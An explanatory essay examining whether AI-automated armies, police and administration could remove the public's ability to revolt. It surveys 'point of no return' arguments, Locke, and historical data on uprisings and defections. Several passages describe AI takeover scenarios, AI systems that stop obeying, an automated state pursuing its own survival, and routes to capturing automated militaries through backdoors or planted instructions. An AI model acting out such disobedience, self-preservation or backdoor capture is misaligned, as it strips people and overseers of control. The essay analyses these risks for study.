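# Could Automating the Military and the State Make Revolution Impossible? The "Point of No Return" in AI-Driven Disempowerment

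## What is the claimed point of no return?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and political power, the point of no return is the date after which a population can no longer prevent or reverse its government's immunity to revolution. Rulers have always needed people to fight, police, keep records and pay taxes, and those people could refuse. Some writers on AI risk think machines could take over so much of this work that refusal would no longer matter. The public would then have lost its last means of correcting a government that had turned against it.

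An *uprising* is a mass attempt, armed or unarmed, to force out a government, and a *revolution* is an uprising that succeeds. In a *coup*, a small group seizes power, usually from inside the state and without mass participation. Soldiers, police and officials can affect the outcome of both. *Defection* is when they refuse orders, stand aside or join an uprising. Much of the argument about AI concerns what happens when nobody is left who could defect.

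### The argument in premises

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) state the claim fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step, without any sudden takeover. They hold that these systems have served people tolerably well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or boycotting, and because the systems have needed human labour and thought to function, so they could not drift too far from what people would tolerate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

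For the state, the need has taken the form of taxes, labour and military service. A government that wanted educated workers and motivated conscripts had reason to offer schooling and political rights in return. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security apparatus with human beings. The argument about revolution then runs as follows:

1. Rulers need human soldiers, police and officials to coerce and administer a population.
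2. Those humans can refuse.
3. Because they can refuse, an uprising can succeed, and the threat of one restrains rulers even when nobody revolts.
4. AI removes the rulers' need for those humans.
5. So the public loses its last safeguard.

Kulveit and colleagues support the first three steps with two observations about security forces. First, a government cannot antagonise its own forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population that supplies them, because those forces can overthrow it or let others do so. Second, a whole security organisation, or one person in it, can decline to carry out an order. The wider population has also kept revolution as a "last resort".

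The argument for step 4 relies on two mechanisms. Autonomous military units replace people who might have refused orders, and surveillance lets the state predict and shut down unrest before it puts any pressure on the government. A state could have either without the other. If it had only the autonomous units, crowds could still form, and if it had only the surveillance, it would still depend on conscripts who might refuse to shoot.

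Step 4 could come true without any ruler plotting against the public, because states compete, and those that rely on humans for defence may fall behind those that don't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the same pressure on military commanders, who will compare human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper machines, and may look irresponsible if they decline the machines. The paper also suggests, counterintuitively, that each country might be wise to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces. It then raises the question of whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons can leave any room for human disobedience.

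As it stands, though, step 5 does not follow from the four premises. Premise 3 is that refusal makes a successful uprising possible, but the conclusion follows only if refusal is the *only* thing that does. Otherwise, a crowd facing machines might still win another way, for instance by stopping work that the machines cannot yet do. Before accepting the conclusion, someone who accepts all four premises can reasonably wait for historical evidence on whether uprisings have won against forces that stayed loyal.

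Premise 3 also combines two claims, one about uprisings and one about the threat of them, and either can be true without the other. An uprising's success depends on what soldiers and officials do, while the threat of one works because of what the ruler *expects* them to do. A ruler who overrates new police drones may stop making concessions years before the drones could defeat a crowd, and a nervous ruler may keep making concessions long after they could.

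The *automation share* is the fraction of a state's coercive or administrative work that machines do without any human having to agree to act. The *threshold* is the degree of automation beyond which a mass uprising can no longer succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do not say where the threshold lies, and they list the search for such tipping points among the open research questions. They also state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. When they introduce the security apparatus, they write that AI could make effective protest increasingly difficult. Later, they write that the security apparatus of a state that has already automated "eliminates the possibility of meaningful protest or revolution". The stronger claim rests on the assumption that the state can pre-empt and resist *any* challenge, which makes the claim true almost by definition.

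It makes sense to read "can no longer succeed" as "is very unlikely to succeed", because the worry may not require revolution to be impossible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which surveys problems that very rapid AI progress could bring, describes in a footnote a stable global totalitarian regime under which a successful revolution remains possible but very unlikely. Such a regime would still destroy most of the expected value of the future. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to a single country. If an uprising has a one in ten thousand chance of success, hardly anyone will join it and no ruler will fear it.

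### Locke and the right of revolution

The idea that the public holds a last safeguard is much older than AI. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that a legislature holds its power on trust, and that if it betrays that trust, the power returns to the people, who may then decide who should hold it. He held that no judge on earth can settle a dispute between a people and a government that sets out to enslave them, so the people may "appeal to Heaven". This means taking up arms and letting God judge who is in the right, according to *Locke's Political Philosophy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

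In 1689, Locke answered the complaint that this doctrine invites constant rebellion by arguing that people put up with a great deal, and rebel only after a long train of abuses has made the design against them visible. He also argued that the doctrine deters abuse, because rulers who see the danger of rebellion have a reason not to start. This second argument is the second half of premise 3.

Two of Locke's other remarks read differently when armed forces are automated. He assumed that an ill-treated people would get an opportunity to resist, since the changes, weaknesses and accidents of human affairs seldom take long to supply one. Automated forces would remove many of those accidents if they work as their buyers hope. Locke also insisted that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. He thought that telling them they may act like free men once "their Chains are on"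 was closer to mockery than relief.

This is in tension with Locke's claim that people revolt only after long abuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages of an AI-run state to look rather good, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In that case, the abuses that would have led people to revolt may come after they have lost their freedom. Locke's right to revolt would survive even then, because it is a moral right, but the argument about AI gives reason to doubt that anyone could still exercise it.

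### What "no return" means

Locke's point about chains resembles one that Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, made in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), although Kokotajlo was writing about AI systems seizing control of the world. People were planning their careers around the expected date of such a takeover. He argued that they should instead plan around the day when those trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly, which might come years before any visible event.

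In one of Kokotajlo's examples, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. So much money depends on them that political opposition blocks every attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power, even though no one has taken over. In another, persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the danger seriously. Kokotajlo quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who draws a comparison with climate change, where the effects come late and the time that matters is when people can still act. Kokotajlo adds that influence might also be lost gradually over several years rather than on a single day.

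A later edit to his post separates points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic. The same distinction applies to revolution. Many governments have made themselves very hard to remove without using AI, so when a population has no prospect of a successful revolt, AI is not necessarily the reason.

A reader of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* on the web forum LessWrong objected that "point of no return" means nothing until someone names the available interventions. The reader's example was a one-kilogram ball in free fall, where the last moment to keep it from hitting the ground depends on what there is to catch it with. If the only means is a net that fails above some momentum X, that moment comes X/9.8 seconds into the fall. (The comment gives the limit as a force, but the calculation works for momentum.) A net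 that can take 49 kilogram-metres per second has to catch the ball within five seconds, and one twice as strong within ten. Because the last moment depends on the net's strength, nobody could calculate it first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Kokotajlo agreed, and said that the post had always defined the date relative to a "we" with some present influence to lose. The critic replied that influence probably declines gradually, with no event that anyone could point to afterwards, and that a pessimist should think most of the loss has already happened. Kokotajlo responded that he measures the loss against whatever influence people have now, so the point lies ahead by definition. This answers the objection, but it makes the date depend on who is asking.

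The critic's point seems right for revolution, and it matters. Voters, courts, striking officials, mutinous officers and crowds are checks of different strengths, and they fail at different times. The ball example also helps explain how the point of no return could come *before* the threshold, even though an uprising could still succeed in between.

One answer is that people won't revolt in time. Few people risk their lives over a procurement programme, and it may be complete by the time it has become a grievance. Another answer is that a revolution changes the rulers but not their incentives. The new government faces the same foreign rivals and has the same reasons to automate its forces, perhaps more, since it has just seen a crowd overthrow its predecessor. So although an uprising is a strong check on a ruler, it may do little to stop a process that any ruler would continue.

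### Hard and soft versions

In a 2025 essay on AI timelines, Gabriel Alfour distinguishes two points of no return. The *hard* point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The *soft* point comes when people will not want to turn them off because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the military, geopolitics or people's romantic lives. Alfour thinks the soft point is likely to come first and is roughly as hard to recover from.

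One commenter noticed that the essay defines the soft version differently, as a lack of geopolitical will to switch the systems off. The commenter questioned how this could be a point of no return, since the will may be absent this year and present in five years. If AI wrecked the labour market and the state failed to help, for example, voters might well elect a government hostile to AI. Alfour conceded that the wording was at fault. He meant a world in which AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern remains.

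The reply changes the claim from a lack of political will to the capture of institutions, which can last even after people change their minds. Suppose a government could dismantle its automated police but no minister wants to. According to the fluctuation objection, that country has not passed a point of no return, however long the situation lasts, because a later minister might want to. It has passed one if the force's commanders, or the companies that run it, can block any minister who tries.

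### Why a failed revolt need not mean no return

People often use "point of no return" for three different things. The first is a threshold, the level of automation at which an uprising would fail. The second is the last date on which particular people, with the means they have, could prevent a state from crossing that threshold. The third is irreversibility, which means that after the crossing, nothing those people can do will bring automation back below the threshold or otherwise restore their hold on the government. A state has passed the point of no return only if those people can neither prevent the crossing nor reverse it. If an uprising would fail, the state has crossed the threshold, but several other ways back might remain.

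A democracy whose citizens don't rely on revolt to change their government could automate its army and police past the threshold and still change governments through elections, as long as the machines obey whoever wins. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would be stable, because politicians who depend less on their citizens have less to lose by ignoring them, and elections can continue after they have stopped deciding much. They may well be right, but this is a further claim about democratic decline and needs its own evidence.

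Automating the military may make coups easier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to capture an automated military, including political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders, and cyberattack. The attacker could be a foreign enemy, the company that built the force, or sitting leaders who want to escape the limits on their power. So an automated military that protects a ruler from a popular uprising may still leave the ruler vulnerable to a handful of engineers. This is little comfort to the public, since a coup would only replace one ruler with another. But it does mean that the regime is not permanent, and a new ruler who needs support might offer concessions to get it.

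Rulers also die, and regimes have often been weak during successions. AI might reduce this weakness too. The same paper argues that a regime finds it hard to keep human supporters loyal forever and would find it much easier with AI supporters, whose values it could store and copy much as religions have preserved their scriptures. If that worked, the AI supporters would keep following the founder's wishes after the founder died. But a succession would leave the regime as vulnerable as before if they obeyed whoever held the office.

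Finally, another state may defeat the regime in war. Locke counted foreign conquest among the ways a society can end. Automation at home does not guarantee that a regime can resist a better-equipped neighbour. This possibility disappears only if one state dominates all the others, or if the people of every state that might intervene have also lost power, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear when they call the loss global and permanent.

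*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states *less* secure in the long run. It argues that these states' heavy reliance on an unaccountable security apparatus is both a strength and a weakness, and that AI is not confined by the borders the apparatus guards. It adds that machines lack the loyalty, honour and readiness for sacrifice that strong states have relied on. The point about borders is plausible, but the one about loyalty is weaker than it seems, because a ruler needs obedience from a police force, and a machine might obey without feeling anything. Such a machine would endanger the ruler mainly if someone else could take command of it, as in a coup.

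### Which work, and whose rule

The argument also depends on which work machines take over. In a *military* version, they replace soldiers and police, so nobody can defect when facing a crowd. But the state may still need tax officials, engineers, clerks and judges, who can also refuse to work, so a government could win every street confrontation and still have nobody to process its payments.

An *administrative* version reverses this. Machines run the offices, so a strike by officials achieves nothing, but the government still depends on human soldiers to fire on mass protests. On its own, this version is a weak reason to think revolution impossible. It better explains how a government might stop needing its citizens' day-to-day cooperation, and so stop bargaining with them.

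*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the *combined* version under the heading of loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies. It argues that even a dictator depends on a coalition of supporters who administer the state and prevent uprisings, and who can abandon or overthrow the dictator if they become dissatisfied. AI that follows the dictator's commands would do both jobs, so the coalition would lose its leverage. Only this version removes every person whose refusal premise 2 refers to. It is also the most demanding version, because two very different kinds of work must be highly automated at once, and rapid progress in one is weak evidence of progress in the other.

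The danger discussed so far is a human ruler who commands obedient machines and whom no one can remove. Much of the literature on points of no return is instead about humans losing control to AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines the point of no return as the point at which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. One way to reach it is for AI to control so much of the government and economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course. He gives even odds that this point comes within ten years of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, though he calls the estimate hand-wavy. He treats a regime of humans with abhorrent values and an obedient AI as a separate danger.

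Humans can rule through AI only if the systems obey their owner, while rule by AI requires systems that disobey. A human ruler can die, lose an election or fall to a rival, but none of these would remove AI systems that had stopped taking orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which nobody seizes power but an automated state comes to pursue its own survival and treats its citizens as inconveniences to manage.

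In practice, a ruler may not know which of these is under way. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that nobody yet knows how to specify what values the most capable AI systems will have. A ruler who automates the army to get rid of unreliable soldiers might therefore end up depending on AI systems whose aims are harder to read than the soldiers' were, and a rebellion that removed the ruler would leave those systems in place.

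## What has decided whether uprisings succeed?

The argument about AI and revolution depends on two claims about the past, that revolution has been a working safeguard and that it worked because rulers needed human soldiers who could refuse orders. The record of uprisings can test both. Many people who worry about automated armies make a slightly different argument, about weapons. They think ordinary people gained political power when cheap arms made them dangerous, and will lose it when armies no longer need human soldiers.

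### Cheap weapons and popular government

The idea that political power depends on who does the fighting is ancient. In *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power*, Stokes-Avery quotes Aristotle's remark that as states grew and their infantry became stronger, more people gained political rights. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski defined the military participation ratio as the share of a population that a state uses for war. He expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal, because rulers who need many fighters have to offer them something. Where the best weapon is expensive or takes a lifetime to master, a small class can do the fighting and keep the rewards.

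The economist Noah Smith applied this to robots in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014). In Smith's account, mounted nobles ruled the battlefield until a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot one off his horse. For centuries afterwards, winning wars meant motivating large numbers of people, and even Stalin and Mao needed popular support. Smith expects that need to end once autonomous drones are cheaper than infantry at any scale. The drones' owners could then do what they liked to everyone else, however unpopular it made them.

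The history fits this thesis badly. Flemish townsmen on foot routed French knights at Courtrai in 1302, English longbowmen did much the same at Crécy in 1346, and Swiss infantry beat mounted nobles several times in the same century. None of them needed guns. The thesis has some local support, since the Swiss cantons had popular assemblies and the Flemish guilds won a share in running their towns. But England, despite its longbowmen, did not give all men the vote until 1918, so if cheap infantry weapons lead to popular government, they take several hundred years to do so. When muskets did spread, they served absolute monarchs well for a long time, and Russia filled its regiments with serfs.

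In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) collected data on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew greatly in the nineteenth century because railways made it possible to field and supply larger ones. They found little evidence that the French Revolution was a turning point. The mass army therefore emerged in roughly the same period as the mass vote, which makes it a better fit in time than gunpowder.

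The same study creates a new difficulty for the idea that popular government depends on mass armies. If so, it should have started to weaken in the late twentieth century, when precise long-range weapons made mass armies less desirable. Instead, there was a wave of new democracies, many of them born of uprisings.

A defender of the thesis could answer that the smaller armies were still human. That seems right, but it changes the thesis. An army that shrinks from a million conscripts to a hundred thousand professionals has a much lower participation ratio, yet its soldiers can still refuse orders. If refusal is what matters, a ruler remains dependent on people until the last indispensable ones leave, and the size of the army is a poor guide to how close that point is.

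### Did rulers concede because they feared revolt?

Military service might also have brought political rights without anyone threatening a revolution. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two mechanisms. In the first, conscripts accept the risk to their lives only if they get the vote in return. In the second, conscription brings large numbers of armed men together, and the government makes concessions because they might turn on it.

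If states grant the vote in exchange for military service, they should extend it to more men mainly *during* wars, when the sacrifice is greatest. If they grant it because they fear revolt, democratic reforms of every kind should come mainly just *after* wars, when the troops are home and no longer fighting a foreign enemy.

Ingesson and colleagues checked both against records that start in 1817. Some men still lacked the vote in 1,371 country-years, and countries extended the vote in 47 of those. Without conscription, the predicted chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5%. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. They found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, after wars or at any other time. Conscript armies did not protect democracies from coups either, for example in Argentina, Turkey and Greece.

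The result supports the claim that states granted rights in exchange for military service, and gives almost no support to the claim that they granted them out of fear of revolution. This evidence is limited, since it covers only 47 events and conscription is a rough proxy for a ruler's dependence on the public. The rights could also be modest. Germany gave all men over 25 the vote in 1871, but the emperor went on choosing the chancellor. A ruler with machines for soldiers would lose this reason to grant rights, even in a country where nobody had ever considered revolting.

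Advanced weapons can also directly help governments repress the public. Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* summarises research by Jacob Hariri and Asger Wingender of the University of Copenhagen, who observe that governments in most countries outside Europe and North America have acquired highly sophisticated weapons while their economies lag far behind. They think this imbalance makes repression easier and democracy less likely to emerge. If they are right, weapons were giving governments an advantage well before anyone could automate a police force.

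Smith's modern evidence for people power is the guerrilla with an AK-47, who made the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan so expensive for the United States. These wars provide little evidence about whether armed citizens can overthrow their own rulers, because the United States could withdraw. A government fighting for survival in its own capital usually can't, and will accept far greater losses before it gives up.

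### How often campaigns have won

Most later work starts from the comparison in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a regime, expel an occupier or secede. The paper defines a campaign as a series of continuous, observable actions, lasting from days to years, with recognisable leaders and a political objective. It counts a campaign as successful if it got what it had demanded within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result.

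By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. The sample mixes revolutions with struggles for independence, so neither figure is exactly the success rate of uprisings against a country's own government.

The bigger worry is how Stephan and Chenoweth chose their sample. They drew the nonviolent campaigns from the literature on nonviolent conflict and asked experts what was missing. They took the violent ones mainly from a database that includes only wars with at least a thousand battle deaths. They acknowledge that the main weakness is that a peaceful movement may leave no record if the police crush it in its first week.

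*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) examines how much this matters. Failed peaceful campaigns are easier to overlook than failed armed revolts because they may leave no deaths or news coverage. Dworschak cites a check of South America by Fabrice Lehoucq, who found thirteen campaigns missing from the original sample. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded, about half the success rate in the original sample. Chenoweth acknowledged some omissions but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for what counts as a campaign.

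Dworschak then reran the eight main regressions in Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), the book that grew out of the article and shares its title, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. In three of them, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, although the printed table marked it as highly significant. According to a footnote, the mark referred to nonviolence and the number of participants taken together. In simulations, adding one failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the main finding.

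Chenoweth and Stephan think peaceful campaigns win largely because more people join them. A regression that holds the number of participants fixed removes that advantage, so a weak result there is compatible with their theory. This defence doesn't address the missing failures.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) go further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, finding that the book misreported some results and that modest changes to the models undo others. They conclude that comparisons between countries give no clear basis for believing that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* also lists their August 2026 working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

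The scholars' disagreement about whether peaceful campaigns do better than armed ones matters less for the question of revolution than it might seem, because the safeguard requires only that uprisings of some kind succeed often enough to worry a ruler. But the missing failures do affect how worried a ruler should be. The 53% applies to movements that grew large enough for historians to notice. If only one attempt in five gets that far, and half of those win, then people deciding whether to join on the first day face a one in ten chance of success.

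### The decline since 2010

Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. These rates are close to the earlier figures, though Chenoweth now counted only successes within a year of a campaign's peak. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s and reached 65% in the 1990s, but fell below 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns have succeeded only 8% of the time since 2010.

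Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns* uses a different version of the data and dates the fall in the nonviolent success rate from 2001. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have failed about 90% of the time since 2010, a much bleaker figure. That figure probably covers a different set of movements from Chenoweth's data. Chenoweth's definition counts a movement that brings down a president as a success even if it doesn't get a democracy.

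Chenoweth doubts that regimes have become much tougher, pointing out that observers tend to call a regime unshakeable until it falls and weak afterwards. Governments may have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. But Chenoweth puts most of the blame on the movements, which have relied on demonstrations, neglected strikes and become smaller. Nonviolent campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7% of a country's population at their peak, compared with 1.3% for those after 2010.

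A rise in massacres doesn't seem to explain the decline either. An earlier study by Chenoweth, summarised in Peace Science Digest, found that 23% of nonviolent campaigns and 68% of violent ones suffered mass killings between 1955 and 2013, and that such killings had become less frequent in recent years. However, 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007 met with some lethal violence, up from 80% between 1900 and 2006.

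Part of the decline may not be real. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn about movements that would once have gone unreported. If researchers missed many small failures in the 1980s and catch them now, both the success rate and the average size of campaigns will appear to fall even if neither has changed. This explanation fits armed revolts poorly, because their failures were always visible. Their success rate has been falling since the 1970s, and Chenoweth observes that rebels lost foreign money and weapons when the Soviet Union broke up.

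The data stop in 2019, when no government had the machines that writers on AI risk describe. So the safeguard had already weakened since the 1990s, before automation could have had much effect on it.

The political scientist Mark Beissinger appears to disagree. In a 2022 interview with the historian Ferenc Laczó, titled *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time*, he discusses a book that covers 343 revolutionary episodes from 1900 to 2014. At least some of the conflict comes from the different periods, because Beissinger compares recent decades with the whole of the last century, and the data end before the worst of the years Chenoweth describes.

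Beissinger's work also helps explain why guns have mattered so little. *Revolution by the numbers* (Beissinger, 2024) reports that 13% of the world's population lived in cities in 1900 and 57% in 2023. Before 1985, 70% of urban revolts were armed, and since then 73% have been unarmed. States concentrate their forces in cities, where armed rebels do badly and unarmed crowds do much better. In the countryside, armed rebels do better than unarmed crowds because they can use distance and rough terrain to hide. Most people now live in cities, where guns help rebels least and large crowds can reach government buildings.

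### How much depends on soldiers

The second belief was that uprisings succeed because soldiers refuse orders. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection whenever security forces failed to carry out orders on a large scale at any time before the campaign ended. They did not count individual deserters or civil servants. Among the 234 campaigns in their model that faced a violent crackdown, defections were associated with a roughly fourfold increase in the chance of success. For nonviolent campaigns alone, they reported that defections made success 46 times more likely. They found no significant effect for violent campaigns.

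The figure of 46 multiplies the *odds* of success against failure, leaving limited successes aside. It does not make any campaign 46 times as likely to win, since half of them win anyway. A campaign that would otherwise have had an even chance of success rises to about 98%, and one that would have had a one-in-ten chance rises to about 84%.

The figure is also fragile. Stephan and Chenoweth report that defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Ignoring the control variables, an odds ratio of 46 then implies defections in only about one in forty of the failed nonviolent campaigns. The estimate uses 94 nonviolent campaigns, fewer than half of which failed, so the odds ratio may depend on a single case. If the data missed defections in even a couple of failed campaigns, the corrected ratio would be much smaller.

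Soldiers' belief that a government will fall can also cause them to disobey it. If they refuse to fire on a crowd and the government survives, it will punish them for mutiny. If they fire and the government falls, its successors may put them on trial. If C is how bad the punishment would be for them and D is how bad the trial would be, then, leaving conscience aside, refusing is safer when the chance that the government falls is greater than C/(C + D). If the punishment is three times as bad as the trial, soldiers will wait until they think the government has a 75% chance of falling. Those who think firing is wrong, or who have relatives in the crowd, will refuse at a lower chance.

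Soldiers who reason like this will desert governments that are already losing. Christoph Dworschak made the same argument in a 2020 study, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* He argued that how a state divides its forces affects which side soldiers expect to win, and so whether they defect. Defection would then be correlated with success even if it contributed nothing. Stephan and Chenoweth say that their design cannot establish causes because it does not record the order of events.

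Defection can be a cause of a government's fall as well as a symptom. Each unit that changes sides makes the fall more likely, which brings the next unit closer to defecting. If every unit waits until the chance of collapse reaches 75%, a government with a 60% chance of falling might survive, but it might collapse within a day if one unit moves early. This is part of why revolutions surprise almost everyone, and it gives soldiers real influence on the outcome even when they are mostly guessing what it will be.

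Refusal also comes in several kinds. Stephan and Chenoweth expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, think the earlier measure combined too many kinds of defection. In their data, peaceful campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the regime openly or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more common in violent campaigns. A peaceful crowd therefore needs rather little from soldiers, who help it even by staying in the barracks.

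If 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved defections by the security forces, the other 48% succeeded without them. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the claim that refusal by soldiers is the public's only safeguard. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may shift their loyalty even where the security forces do not, as in many of the revolutions of 1989. Chenoweth also cites the white business owners in South Africa who came to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions, and the unions and professional associations that stopped cooperating with Sudan's government in 2019.

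I would not take the 48% at face value, however, and two uprisings in Kyiv show the trouble with it.

According to Beissinger, soldiers of the city's garrison mutinied in 1905 and paraded through the streets. Loyal troops surrounded them and opened fire, killing 40 and wounding 200. The workers' council then rebelled, armed with revolvers, hunting guns and garden spades, and lasted four days. So a mutiny is not enough when other units stay loyal.

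In 2004, close to a million people gathered on the same square to protest against a stolen election. The government considered a crackdown but backed off because it feared the consequences of using violence against so large a crowd. It gave in after seventeen days. No troops attacked the protesters, and the only death was apparently from a heart attack. When a government never orders a crackdown, its troops never have to decide whether to obey, so a case like this can end without any recorded defections. Yet doubts about the troops may be part of what holds a government back. A ruler with reliable machines would have fewer such doubts, and some of the victories in the 48% might not have happened.

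### Four recent uprisings

Four uprisings since 2024 fall outside Chenoweth's data. In the summer of 2024, students in Bangladesh began protesting against a quota that reserved government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Security forces and supporters of the ruling party killed hundreds of people. On 4 August, army commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The next day, as crowds marched on the capital, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India.

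This is about the closest match to the argument in recent history. But the generals decided only after weeks of killing had failed to clear the streets, so they may also have been judging which side would win.

Nepal's government fell in September 2025, after young people protested against corruption and a ban on social media platforms. Police shot dead about twenty protesters in one day. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned the next day, while crowds set fire to parliament and other government buildings. The army did not have to mutiny, because the police had done most of the shooting. It took control of the streets that night and helped negotiate an interim government.

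In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began the same month. In October an elite army unit joined the protesters and urged other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and within days the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, was president. Soldiers who protect the public by refusing to shoot can also take power themselves. Sean Paul Ashley finds a wider pattern in nonviolent revolutions between 1945 and 2013. Coups and civil wars were more likely after revolutions in which security forces defected, and the new regimes were less democratic.

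In Iran, by contrast, the security forces held together and the government survived. Protests over the collapse of the currency began in late December 2025 and grew into a vast uprising against the Islamic Republic. In January 2026 the security forces put it down with live fire, killing thousands of people, and reportedly brought in militiamen from abroad to help.

Iran's street cameras may have helped, but humans did the shooting. A state can therefore defeat a very large uprising with hardly any automation if enough armed men will kill for it. Iran had spent decades building forces to protect the regime, above all the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij militia, which are separate from the regular army. Their members have a great deal to lose if the regime falls. That might lead them to abandon a doomed government, but it also gives them a strong reason to keep the government from reaching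 that point.

The reports of foreign militiamen, if accurate, fit the soldiers' calculation above. A fighter who can go home after the government falls has little to fear from its successors, so D is small and C/(C + D) is close to one. He is also less likely to have relatives in the crowd. Rulers have long hired outsiders for such reasons. Doing so is a partial substitute for what automation could provide, but foreign fighters need pay, transport and usually the goodwill of whoever commands them at home.

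Iran's failed uprising suggests that automation would make less difference in some countries than in others. Where a ruler already has forces that will fire on protesters, machines would mostly make repression cheaper and more reliable. In a country like Bangladesh, where the army could and did stand apart from the prime minister, machines might have changed the result. One defeat does not show that uprisings in Iran can never succeed. It is consistent with a 5% or a 40% chance of success, and a divided leadership or a lost war could change the odds.

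### An unarmed safeguard

Modern publics have not usually removed their rulers by taking up arms, which is what Locke and Smith both had in mind. More than nine in ten armed campaigns since 2010 have failed. Those that won often had help. Stephan and Chenoweth estimate that support from a foreign state nearly tripled a violent campaign's chances of success, though this result is only weakly significant. Private guns seem to have done little to protect the public from its own government.

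Unarmed protesters are not always peaceful. Nepal's crowds burned down the seat of government, and Chenoweth and Shay find that incidental violence by protesters has become more common. The government in Kyiv in 2004 was afraid of an unarmed crowd because several hundred thousand people can overrun a palace without rifles, and can bring a city to a halt for as long as they stay.

Before AI, this safeguard worked better for removing rulers than for improving government. Once a large movement existed, it removed the ruler perhaps half the time in the late twentieth century and perhaps a third of the time in the 2010s. Both figures are probably too high because failed movements are missing from the data. Beissinger finds that urban revolutions usually bring some early gains in freedom, which often fade, while corruption stays high because the new rulers inherit the old state intact. Ukrainians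 kept Viktor Yanukovych out of office in 2004, but he returned through elections within a few years.

Nobody has measured well how much the threat of revolt deters rulers. When a ruler holds back for fear of a revolt, no revolt happens, so lists of campaigns leave out the cases where the threat worked best. Ingesson and colleagues looked for the threat's effect on democracy, where it should have shown up, and did not find it, but a ruler can make many other concessions.

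Automated forces would probably reduce armed rebels' chances of success only slightly, since armed rebels usually lost to human soldiers anyway. Unarmed crowds have more to lose, because they have relied on opponents who could have shot them but would not, or who were not sure that others on their own side would shoot.

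## What changes when machines replace soldiers and police?

Human forces limit a ruler in four ways. Individuals can refuse orders, whole units can change sides, there are only so many soldiers to send, and an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to depose one. In the military version of the claim, machines would remove all four limits. How far they would do so depends first on whether each machine still needs a human operator.

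### Refusal and remote control

A remotely controlled drone still needs someone to steer it and decide to fire, and that person can refuse. But drones reduce the number of willing people a ruler needs. Suppose only 5,000 soldiers in an army of 100,000 would shoot at their fellow citizens. On foot, they may be too few to hold a capital. If each could operate ten armed machines, they could do the work of 50,000, and the ruler wouldn't have to rely on the other 95,000. The operators could also sit so far from the crowd that they wouldn't recognise a relative in it.

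An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without an operator, and only weapons of this kind count towards the automation share. A few senior officers would still have to send the weapons out, and they could refuse. Ordinary soldiers, whose reluctance has helped many crowds, would no longer have that choice.

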